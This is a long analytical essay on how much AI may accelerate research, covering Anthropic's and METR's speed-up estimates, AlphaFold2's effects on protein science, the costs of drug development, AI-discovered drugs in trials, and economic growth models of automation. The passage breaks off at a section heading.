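The figure of 16 is a ratio of prices. According to the Chinese account 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), the team assumed that a researcher costs $95 an hour, that an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace an hour of human work. The agent therefore does $95 worth of human work for $6, a ratio of 15.8. Halving the assumed price of AI would double the ratio to about 32 without any new evidence about how science works.

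The estimates for today's AI also depend heavily on prices. The team concluded that current AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a research project. If each of those hours costs $6 instead of $95, the same budget pays for 1.34 times as many projects at the low end and 1.95 times as many at the high end. The published results are close to this, ranging from 1.35 for the arts to 2.02 for statistics, so bottlenecks have little effect on them. Their accuracy depends on whether the 27% and 52% are right, and those figures come from combining scientists' survey answers with a language model's ranking of tasks.

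Bottlenecks matter much more in the scenario where AI does everything except physical work. In agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, physical tasks take up about 40% of research hours. With g at 0.6, C at 15.8 and θ at −1, Jones's formula gives a speed-up of 3.3, within the published range of 3 to 4. Because physical work is the limit, chemistry would stay near 3 or 4 even with perfect models. The arts need little physical work, and their low speed-up today reflects how poorly AI handles interpretation, so better models could raise it.

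The median share of research hours that AI could take over is 38%. 新智元 translates this into nearly two days of a five-day week, which is too high because teaching, reviewing and other non-research work take up 63.4% of scientists' time in the dataset that Anthropic used. If AI didn't help with any of that work, the saving would be 14% of the week, or about two thirds of a day. This is close to the seven hours that scientists reported to Google.

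Hermle, Jones and Althoff present these numbers as scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the calculation doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, or for the quality of the hypotheses. The study agrees with Jones's model but is not fully independent of it, because Jones is one of the study's lead authors. Althoff helped create the dataset of research tasks.

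### A test in a field with almost no physical work

AI research has few physical steps, so the model predicts large gains there. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

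The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of it because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.

METR's estimate, Anthropic's 1.96 for computer science and the near-doubling that OpenAI's users reported measure different things, so they shouldn't be combined. METR estimated how fast one company's models improve, Anthropic calculated what a budget could buy at assumed prices, and OpenAI asked people how long their tasks take. It is mostly a coincidence that all three figures are near two. Only METR's starts from measured results, and it concerns a company with unusually good access to AI and computing power.

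METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. An Anthropic researcher quoted by 新智元 is less sure, saying that writing code is no longer a bottleneck but ideas and computing power still are. Computing power limits AI research much as laboratory work limits chemistry, because many ideas can only be tested with a long and expensive training run.

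### The backlog of untested hypotheses

If AI speeds up hypothesis generation more than testing, the backlog of untested hypotheses should grow. Suppose a laboratory produces ten hypotheses a month and tests all of them. One in ten turns out to be right, so it makes one discovery a month. AI then raises output to 30 hypotheses a month, and faster analysis allows 12 tests a month. The backlog grows by 18 a month and reaches 216 after a year, but discoveries rise only from 1 to 1.2 a month.

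The extra hypotheses can still be useful, because the laboratory can choose the 12 most promising of the 30 to test. If careful selection doubled the success rate to one in five, the laboratory would make 2.4 discoveries a month with the same equipment. Most of that gain would come from better selection rather than from the number of hypotheses.

Scientists had more ideas than time to test them long before AI, so a backlog of untested hypotheses alone doesn't prove that testing has become the limit. Some of the backlog may be chatbot proposals that nobody would have bothered to write down before. A rise in what laboratories are willing to pay for an extra experiment, or in waiting times at shared facilities, would be a better sign.

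### Physical work or good questions

If AI can do the analysis and the writing, the step that holds research back could be either running physical experiments or choosing questions worth answering.

In laboratory sciences, physical work is a bigger obstacle than ideas, measured by the hours each takes. If people had to do only the ideas, which take about 7% of research time, and machines did the rest at Anthropic's assumed prices, Jones's formula with θ at −1 would give a speed-up of about 11. The speed-up would be 3.3 if people had to do the 40% of work that is physical. But ideas matter more than their hours suggest, because all the work that follows a badly chosen question is wasted, and far more work can follow when machines run experiments cheaply.

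The most detailed evidence that AI chooses poor questions comes from economics, which involves almost no laboratory work. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) examined 912 papers from a University of Zurich project in which language models chose the question, found data, ran the analysis and wrote the paper without human help. Li compared them with 41 recent papers by people in two leading journals. When an AI judge compared an AI paper with a human one, the human paper won 83% of the time.

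Li then scored each paper's idea and execution separately. A language model reduced the abstract and introduction to a summary of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on where thousands of earlier papers had been published, estimated the chance that the idea was exceptional. The average estimate was 47.1% for the human papers and 16.5% for the AI papers. A separate model read the full papers and rated the execution, giving human papers an average of 4.38 out of 5 and AI papers 3.84. The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li divides 2.23 by the sum of the two gaps and concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the difference in quality.

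That percentage is less precise than it looks. A noisy rating makes a gap look smaller in standard deviations, so part of the contrast may come from differences between the two measuring tools. The comparison also sets every paper the AI system produced against human papers that top journals had selected, and whose authors had probably already dropped many worse ideas. The models that rated ideas were trained on journal prestige, which favours papers that resemble those in prestigious journals.

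The Zurich system's design also narrows its ideas. It looks for policy changes that affected some places and not others, and 74% of its papers compare how the two groups changed over time. Only 24% of the human papers use this method. A system with a different starting point might have generated more varied research questions.

One of the two judging models put 23% of the AI papers (about 209) and 73% of the human papers (30) in the top category for ideas. Its ratings were generous, since only nine of the 41 human papers had appeared in the *American Economic Review*, the only one of the two journals that belongs in that category. The other model rated the AI papers far lower. If even a tenth of the 209 ideas deserved the top rating, the shortage would be of reliable ways to find good ideas rather than of the ideas themselves. AI's problem with questions would then look more like the backlog.

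Choosing a question is also a different skill from choosing the experiments to answer it. The Zurich system had to decide what was worth studying. When people supply the problem, software can already choose experiments well, as it did in the test against 50 chemists. Li's paper dates from April 2026, and newer language models may choose better questions.

Quick feedback may explain the gap between the two skills. Anthropic's team found a correlation of 0.78 between AI's estimated ability at a research task and how well the task suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A model can learn from thousands of experiments that finish within hours, but it can't easily learn which economic question will matter in ten years, because the reward arrives too late. Language models produced most of the ratings behind this correlation, so it may partly reflect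 how such models rate research tasks. Still, it suggests that AI will learn to choose good questions soonest in fields where someone can quickly tell whether a question was good.

### Whether robots and simulations can remove the physical limit

Anthropic's ceiling of 3 to 4 for laboratory sciences assumes that people keep doing the physical work. Robots could take over that work, or accurate simulations could make some of it unnecessary. In Jones's model, either change would move tasks from humans to machines, which is the most effective kind of improvement.

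How much it would help depends on what the robots cost. Take a field where 40% of the work is physical and AI does everything else at Anthropic's prices, with θ at −1:

| Who does the physical work | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| People | 3.3 |
| Robots do half, at a third of the human cost | 4.6 |
| Robots do all of it, at a third of the human cost | 6.9 |
| Robots do all of it, at the same cost as people | 3.3 |

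A robot that costs as much as the technician it replaces does not increase progress per dollar, though it may finish sooner because it works at night. Cheap robots would roughly double the gain in this example, but the gain would still be far below 16 because language models are much cheaper, relative to people, than the robots are.

Robots can't shorten waiting times. They can tend many cell cultures at once, but each culture grows at its own pace. Running more experiments in parallel helps when scientists know in advance what they want to test, but much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

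Simulation avoids the delay of waiting for something to grow. AlphaFold shows how large the gain can be when a prediction is good enough to replace a measurement. But it was trained on a large collection of protein structures that scientists had measured in the laboratory, and few fields have a comparable collection. The other fields need experiments to produce that data first, so automated laboratories may initially matter most as a source of training data.

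A simulation can also be wrong in ways that only an experiment reveals. The predictions behind the A-Lab's disputed targets did not account for the way elements can mix in a crystal, and more computing power would have produced more targets with the same mistake. Chemists had to examine the X-ray measurements closely to find it.

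## From a cheaper research step to a usable medicine

A discovery in biology helps patients only after someone has turned it into a treatment, tested it on people and won approval to sell it. Medicine is a good field for studying the value of a cheaper research step because economists have estimated how long each stage of drug development takes, what it costs and how often drugs fail. It also offers an unusually clear case of AI making one step almost free.

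In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes with nearly the accuracy of an experiment, along with predictions for 365,000 proteins. A year later the collection covered nearly every known protein. Before AlphaFold2, working out the shape of a single protein took months or years in the laboratory and could cost $100,000 or more. The release surprised the field and provided far more new information about some proteins than others. Economists call this a natural experiment because they can compare the proteins it affected most with those it barely affected.

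### What AlphaFold2 changed

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, first studied the scientists whose work AlphaFold2 seemed most likely to replace. They counted 61,638 protein structures that laboratories deposited in a public archive between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits didn't fall after AlphaFold2's release, and top journals kept publishing the results. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects. They also didn't move in large numbers to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly.

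Structural biologists may prefer to keep doing what they trained for, but they also have scientific reasons to. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. The program also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need to know its shape when a particular molecule is attached.

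The predictions did make the experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, which produced nearly three quarters of the structures, scientists grow a crystal of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays, and calculate the protein's shape from the results. The calculation is much easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. Among proteins with no similar structure in the archive, the share solved this way was just under half before the release and rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By the end of the period, scientists had started from an AlphaFold2 prediction for more than half of the unusual proteins solved this way, compared with 10% of the others.

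For the effect on other research, Hill and Stein used about 547,000 proteins from a database that biologists curate for scientific importance. Around 8% already had a measured structure in 2021, so a prediction added little, and these served as the control group. The rest gained a structure for the first time. The solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates:

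relative effect = (growth in papers on unsolved proteins ÷ growth in papers on solved proteins) − 1

After AlphaFold2's release, the number of papers on unsolved proteins rose 16% to 25% relative to the number on solved ones, depending on how papers covering several proteins are counted. That is the effect over the whole period since the release, and by 2024 it was 35% to 40%. A 20% effect would mean, for example, that papers on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 132 while papers on solved ones rose from 100 to 110 (1.32 ÷ 1.10 − 1). These figures exclude papers that report structures. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before 2021, and by 2024 papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold2, so the program probably caused the difference.

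One of these papers concerns fertilisation. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer, but not how it recognises sperm. Using AlphaFold2's structure of a little-known protein, Tmem81, the team proposed that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and then confirmed this with experiments.

The increase is relative to papers on solved proteins, so it may reflect researchers changing subject more than doing extra research. Judging by Hill and Stein's averages, solved and unsolved proteins attracted roughly equal numbers of papers before the release. If the total had stayed the same, moving five papers in every hundred from solved to unsolved proteins would produce a relative gain of 22%.

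Hill and Stein found no such shift in drug research. An early step in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to a protein, and published tests on the newly predicted proteins did not rise significantly up to 2024. A modest increase could have gone unnoticed, because only 1% of the proteins had any recorded tests and drug companies keep much of this work private.

A protein's structure may not be enough to start a drug project, because a company first needs evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease. Hill and Stein think this explanation is more likely than the alternative, that scientists had already measured the structures of most proteins that matter for medicine. The alternative fits poorly with a US government programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, since approved drugs target only about 15% of those. In Kellogg Insight's *What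 Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*, Hill calls structure prediction "only one piece of a very large puzzle". Papers on the disease role of newly predicted proteins have increased sharply since 2023, so drug research may follow.

A second evaluation is less encouraging about where the experiments went. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For fully covered proteins, AlphaFold2's release raised deposits of experimental structures by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase, and those that laboratories did produce were mostly of proteins closely related to solved ones.

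This is compatible with much of what Hill and Stein found. Deposits on some proteins can rise relative to others while the total stays flat, and papers that use structures can spread to new proteins while the experiments that measure structures don't. But Hill and Stein also cite a study by Qian (2026) in which experimentalists moved away from well-predicted proteins, which is hard to reconcile with the 41% rise. It is fairly safe to conclude that AlphaFold2 hasn't made experiments redundant, but researchers still disagree about which experiments it encourages.

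Later AI models will train on the results of today's experiments, so it matters which protein structures researchers determine now. Mohnen and Gans found that researchers were determining more structures of proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, which AlphaFold2's successors need, but fewer from unfamiliar protein families.

### The cost of an approved drug

The protein's structure matters mainly near the beginning of drug development, which takes about ten years. A company has to find a drug and study it in cells and animals before testing it on people. Phase 1 trials then mostly test safety in a few dozen people, Phase 2 trials give the first serious indication of whether the drug works, and Phase 3 trials test it on hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally, a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US, reviews the evidence.

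Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, used data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate averages for each stage. The last two columns below are calculated from the others. Because trials overlap, durations run from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | Months | Cost per drug tested | Share that move on | Chance of approval from this stage | Cost per approved drug |
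|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31 | $11.8 million | 68% | 8.5% | $139 million |
| Phase 1 | 17 | $7.1 million | 60% | 12.5% | $57 million |
| Phase 2 | 27 | $21.0 million | 36% | 20.8% | $101 million |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $89.3 million | 66% | 57.8% | $154 million |
| FDA review | 16 | $2.6 million | 88% | 88.3% | $3 million |
| Total | 117 | $131.8 million | | | $454 million |

The final column includes the cost of failures:

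expected cost per approved drug = the sum, over all stages, of (cost of the stage ÷ chance that a drug entering it wins approval)

A drug entering Phase 2 has a 20.8% chance of approval (0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883), so nearly five drugs go through Phase 2 for every one approved. At $21 million per drug, Phase 2 costs $101 million for each approval.

Sertkaya and colleagues give a higher total of $516 million, which includes about $41 million for studies after approval and an FDA review cost about $21 million higher than this formula gives. Other published estimates range from $314 million to $4.46 billion, so the comparison between stages is more useful than the total.

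If AI made everything before human trials free and instant, it would save $139 million per approved drug and 31 of the 117 months. If AI instead left the early work unchanged but doubled the Phase 2 success rate from 36% to 72% by helping companies choose better drugs, it would save $148 million per approved drug, because half as many drugs would have to go through the first three stages for each approval.

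| Change | Saving per approved drug | Saving including the cost of capital | Time saved for a successful drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before human trials becomes free and instant | $139 million | $353 million | 31 months |
| Phase 2 success doubles | $148 million | $314 million | None |

The cost of capital is what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, which Sertkaya and colleagues put at 11% a year. Including it means that making early work free, rather than doubling the success rate, saves more money, because a company spends the early money about a decade before it can sell anything. The savings are close enough that neither change is clearly better. Free early work saves more time for any particular drug, but doubling the success rate would also halve the number of failed attempts, which could save years for patients whose disease has no treatment.

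The first row probably overstates what AI could save. The early stage includes animal toxicity tests, which would still cost money even with a better algorithm. The stage's cost is also uncertain, because Sertkaya and colleagues had little direct data and relied on a ratio from an earlier study of companies' reported spending.

Smaller improvements are more realistic. Halving the cost of the early stage would save $69 million per approved drug, about as much as raising Phase 2 success from 36% to 47%. An AI system that picks slightly better targets could therefore be worth as much as one that halves the cost of early laboratory work.

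### Eroom's law

Input costs in drug research have already fallen for several decades. Between 1950 and 2010, DNA sequencing, chemical screening, X-ray crystallography and computer-aided design all spread widely or became orders of magnitude cheaper, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. Over the same period, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. This trend is called Eroom's law, after Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

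Jack Scannell and colleagues, who coined the name in 2012, proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to improve on old ones. Many effective medicines are now cheap generics, so a drug that would have been a breakthrough in 1960 may not be worth selling.
- Regulators became more cautious. They tend to add safety requirements after something goes wrong and seldom remove them.
- Companies spent too freely. They hired more people and funded more projects because that had seemed to work before.
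- Companies overrated mass screening. They tested huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, although success in such tests often doesn't carry over to patients.

Automation can reduce overspending if companies keep the savings instead of putting them into more projects. It does little about regulation, except perhaps make the paperwork cheaper. It may also increase the competition from old drugs, because later drugs will have to beat every good drug that AI finds now.

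Automation's effect on the screening problem depends on what companies automate. Suppose one molecule in 100 would help patients, and an animal test passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the useless ones. Out of 10,000 molecules, 90 good ones and 2,970 useless ones pass, so 2.9% of those that reach human trials will work. A robot that tests 100,000 molecules finds ten times as many good ones, but 97.1% of the drugs entering trials will still fail, and trials account for most of the spending. If a better test still passed 90% of the good molecules but only 10% of the useless ones, 8.3% of the drugs entering trials would work. Faster screening mostly repeats what the industry did while its productivity was falling. Predicting how drugs act in people would address the cause of the high failure rate, but it requires human data, which comes mainly from trials.

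The decline may have stopped, but it isn't clear that AI is the reason. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, and describes the recent improvement in efficiency as transient. The consulting firm Deloitte calculates that the expected return on large companies' late-stage drugs rose to 7.0% in 2025, its third consecutive annual increase. But a few companies with new obesity drugs account for much of that rise, and the median return was only 4.0%.

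The number of drugs in development fell by 3.9% to 22,940 at the start of 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. This suggests that AI is not yet adding a large number of new candidates. However, part of the fall comes from a change in how the data company Citeline collects its figures. Companies have also been dropping weaker projects, which would be a sensible use of better predictions.

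### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

In the best-known early tally, published in 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase 1, and about 40% in Phase 2. Estimates of the normal rate vary a lot. The Phase 1 figure is well above the 60% in Sertkaya and colleagues' data. But Knowledge Portalia's comparison of estimates includes a study of older drugs that put success at 80.7% in Phase 1 and 57.7% in Phase 2. By that standard, AI-discovered drugs were no better than average in Phase 1 and worse in Phase 2.

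The Phase 2 figure came from only about ten drugs, four of which succeeded. With so few drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. AI could therefore have doubled the Phase 2 success rate or lowered it. Companies also have some freedom in what they call a success and which drugs they credit to AI.

Later results are mixed. BenevolentAI's eczema cream failed a mid-stage trial in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels after early signs of benefit didn't last. But in December 2025 Takeda reported success in two Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-discovered depends on how the term is defined.

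Of the drugs created with generative AI, rentosertib is probably the furthest along. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar and stiffen, and patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis. AI picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a drug candidate took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's account of the work.

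The first trial in patients lasted 12 weeks and involved 71 people, split between three dosing schedules and a placebo. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare side effects including liver problems and diarrhoea. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. This is promising for a disease in which existing drugs only slow the decline. But each group had about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

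Insilico then skipped the usual larger Phase 2 trial and went straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. In Sertkaya and colleagues' data, about 68% of lung and airway drugs that enter Phase 3 are approved. Rentosertib's chances are probably lower, since it has not gone through a trial that eliminates many drugs.

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each. According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the company expects to enroll the last patient by November 2028, have first results by December 2029, and receive approval by September 2030.

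Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the drug will have taken almost 11 years if everything goes to plan. The average for lung and airway drugs in Sertkaya and colleagues' data is about ten, although their clock may start a little later. AI appears to have cut about a year from the early work, but the time taken by the rest of the process offset that gain. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI greatly speeds up the work before human trials, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

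Much of the delay comes from recruiting patients. Insilico expects to spend 26 months finding patients, whom it will then treat for 12 months. Software that found suitable patients sooner could save more time on this drug than designing the molecule in a single day would have.

### A century of biology in ten years

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a much bolder forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that once AI matches or exceeds top scientists in most fields, it could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Anthropic sells AI to drug companies, so Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing the forecast.

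At today's pace, the stages from Phase 1 to approval take 86 months, or just over seven years. Even if the AI found a perfect drug on its first day, no patient could buy it within five years. Only drugs that entered trials in the first 34 months would reach the market within ten years.

The number of volunteers is another limit. A drug that completes development needs about 2,500 trial participants, according to Sertkaya and colleagues' figures. The US approves around 50 new drugs a year, or about 5,000 in a century. Testing that many would take 12 million participants if no drug failed. At today's failure rates, it would take about 32 million, most of them within a few years.

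Amodei anticipated the objection about trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a big, long trial. Drugs that work very well move faster, he says, citing the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised within a year. He also expects AI to improve predictions of what will work in people. His forecast covers progress in biology as a whole, where a few new methods could matter more than thousands of separate drugs, so counting approvals may be the wrong way to test it.

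His point about large effects is statistically sound, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. There are also precedents, such as saquinavir, the first drug of its type against HIV. Hill and Stein describe how it reached the market in 1995 after about six years instead of the usual 10 to 15. But regulators had created faster procedures because of the AIDS emergency. The Covid trials also finished quickly, partly because so many people were catching the virus, an advantage that trials for slow diseases don't have.

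A stronger drug would take less time to test. If rentosertib worked twice as well as Insilico expects, for example, its trial might need only 80 patients instead of 320. At the planned rate, the company would recruit them in six or seven months, and the results would arrive about a year and a half sooner. Each patient would still need 52 weeks of treatment.

A smaller trial also reveals less about safety. Suppose half the patients take the drug and it causes a serious side effect in one person in 100. A trial of 320 patients has about an 80% chance of including at least one case, but a trial of 80 has a 33% chance. Regulators would have to accept more uncertainty about rare harms, or approve the drug early and monitor the patients who take it.

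## From faster research to economic growth

Automated research could raise the growth rate of the whole economy if discoveries came faster in many fields and firms put them to use. History gives some reason for doubt. Average income in the US has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that brought electric light, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Many of these inventions made research easier too, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate, as Charles Jones of Stanford observes in an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). (Benjamin Jones, who modelled a single laboratory, is a different economist.)

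Some economists expect AI to continue this pattern, while others think growth could explode. Both groups use very similar equations and disagree mainly about how soon the economy will stop needing human work.

### Why doubling research productivity once is not enough

A simple version of the equation is:

growth rate of knowledge = a × R ÷ A³

R is research effort, A is the existing stock of knowledge, and a reflects how good researchers' tools and methods are. Dividing by A³ makes each advance harder than the last, so once knowledge has doubled, the same percentage growth takes eight times the effort. The power of 3 comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which bases it on Bloom and colleagues' estimates of falling research productivity. Economists call such models semi-endogenous, meaning that growth comes from research but its long-run rate depends on how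 fast research effort grows.

If effort grows by 3% a year, knowledge (*A*) can grow by a steady 1% a year, because *A*³ then also grows by 3%. Suppose an AI tool doubles *a* overnight and never improves again. The table assumes that income per person rises in line with knowledge.

| Years after the tool arrives | Growth rate | Income compared with no tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | The same |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% higher |
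| 25 | 1.3% | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% higher |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 26% higher |

The extra growth fades because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Income ends up 26% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain, but the growth rate returns to where it started. To hold growth at 2%, the tool would have to keep improving by 3% a year, so that *a* doubles again every 23 years.

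The boost to growth fades so slowly that a level effect can look like a growth effect for a long time. Someone with only the first ten years of data could easily conclude that the tool had raised growth permanently.

### If researchers can be copied

Research effort has grown because countries have trained more scientists, which they can't do forever if their populations stop growing. But anyone with enough chips can run more copies of an AI researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency improvements, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, to population growth. Exponential growth would stop if the number of AI researchers were fixed, just as it would with a fixed number of human researchers.

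Suppose machines do all the research, and greater knowledge makes it possible to run more of them, through better algorithms or a richer economy that buys more chips. Each doubling of knowledge makes further progress eight times harder, so the outcome depends on whether it also multiplies the machines by more than eight. If the first doubling takes 40 years:

| Machine researchers after each doubling of knowledge | Time each doubling takes |
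|---|---|
| 4 times as many | 40 years, then 80, then 160 |
| 8 times as many | 40 years every time |
| 16 times as many | 40 years, then 20, then 10 |

In the last row the doublings come so quickly that knowledge becomes infinite within 80 years. Economists call this a singularity or explosive growth. A real economy would run short of energy, materials or something else first, so the useful prediction is that growth would keep accelerating until it hit such a limit.

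This loop runs through research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a second route to explosive growth, drawn from the economic literature, in which machines replace workers throughout the economy. Output can then be used to buy more machines, which produce more output, without waiting for new workers to grow up.

### What free thinking would be worth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. But if some essential tasks still need people, even as few as 5% of all tasks, those tasks take up a growing share of costs and eventually limit how fast the economy can grow.

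In Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls the remaining tasks "weak links". His estimate of what AI could add if it did all cognitive work perfectly and at no cost is surprisingly small. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and he assumes that half of this pays for cognitive work, so the share to automate is one third. The formula, which he derives with Christopher Tonetti, is:

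output after ÷ output before = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to the automated tasks, and σ (sigma) measures how well tasks substitute for one another, as θ does in Benjamin Jones's model of the laboratory. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If σ is ½, equivalent to θ = −1, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓), or 1.5.

If the 50% gain from infinite free thinking arrived over 20 years, it would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth, doubling the American rate for that period. The published version of the essay gives a gain of only 19%, according to Conversable Economist. The formula produces that figure with the same one-third share if σ is 0.3.

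The formula also holds the amount of other work fixed, so it assumes that office workers replaced by AI don't take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the gain with σ at ½ would be 125%, not 50%. The actual gain is probably between these figures, because retraining accountants as electricians takes time and some would be less productive than existing electricians. The estimate also leaves out any effect of free cognitive labor on the pace of discovery.

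### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti include that effect in their model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and automating those tasks makes it cheaper to produce both goods and more ideas. Fitting the model to US history, they estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and now take over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

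In the best-known results, from the January 2026 draft, output is 4% above its earlier path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. The simulation starts in 2020, so these figures are for 2040 and 2060. In March the economists lowered σ and added a second case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| Version | σ | Φ | Output above its earlier path in 2040 | In 2060 |
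|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, based on history | 0.5 | 1.40 | 4% | 19% |
| March, based on history | 0.3 | 0.95 | 3% | 13% |
| March, based on the computer industry | 0.3 | 2.06 | 140% | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Φ (phi) measures the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. Above 1, growth explodes, as it does in the example where machine researchers multiply 16-fold. Below 1, it settles at a rate that depends on population growth, n:

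long-run growth rate = Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

With the population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.67 gives long-run growth of 2%. At 0.95, growth is 19%, and at 1 it has no limit. Small changes in the inputs can therefore lead to very different long-run outcomes. The January and March economies match the same history, but only the January one has explosive growth.

The two drafts give much more similar results for the next few decades. Even the economy in the January draft takes about 178 years to explode, by the economists' rough calculation. Slides that Charles Jones presented in May give 4% for 2040 and 15% for 2060.

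All these figures depend on estimates of which tasks machines did in each decade. Jones and Tonetti got these estimates by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic", so the history behind the forecast is much less certain than the precise results suggest. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum speed at which machines have improved relative to people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

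### How soon the last human tasks disappear

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) models a network of fields in which progress in one helps research in others. In this model, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough, according to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026).

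This is consistent with the mathematics of weak links, since Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once machines improve quickly everywhere. The two groups disagree about the speed of automation, specifically about whether the tasks that still need people will be automated before they slow everything else down.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the same point about its disagreement with Charles Jones. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. The post attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, while Jones's assumptions put this in the 2040s or later. After that, σ would no longer matter much, because humans would not be the weak links.

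At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, machines take about 41 years to automate half of the remaining human tasks. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, they take about 17 years. Doing so in five years would require a rate of 14%, more than three times that of the fastest industry in Jones and Tonetti's data. The data end in 2023, so they can't show whether language models have begun to change the trend.

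Judging by history, growth in the economy as a whole is more likely to accelerate slowly than quickly over the next decade or two. Jones and Tonetti's examples of weak links include rewiring an old building and looking after a confused patient at night. Both involve physical work in places that differ every time, and good language models are only weak evidence that cheap robots will soon do such jobs. The historical average for the whole economy is a much poorer guide to AI research, where few tasks are physical.

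### An estimate that leaves out science

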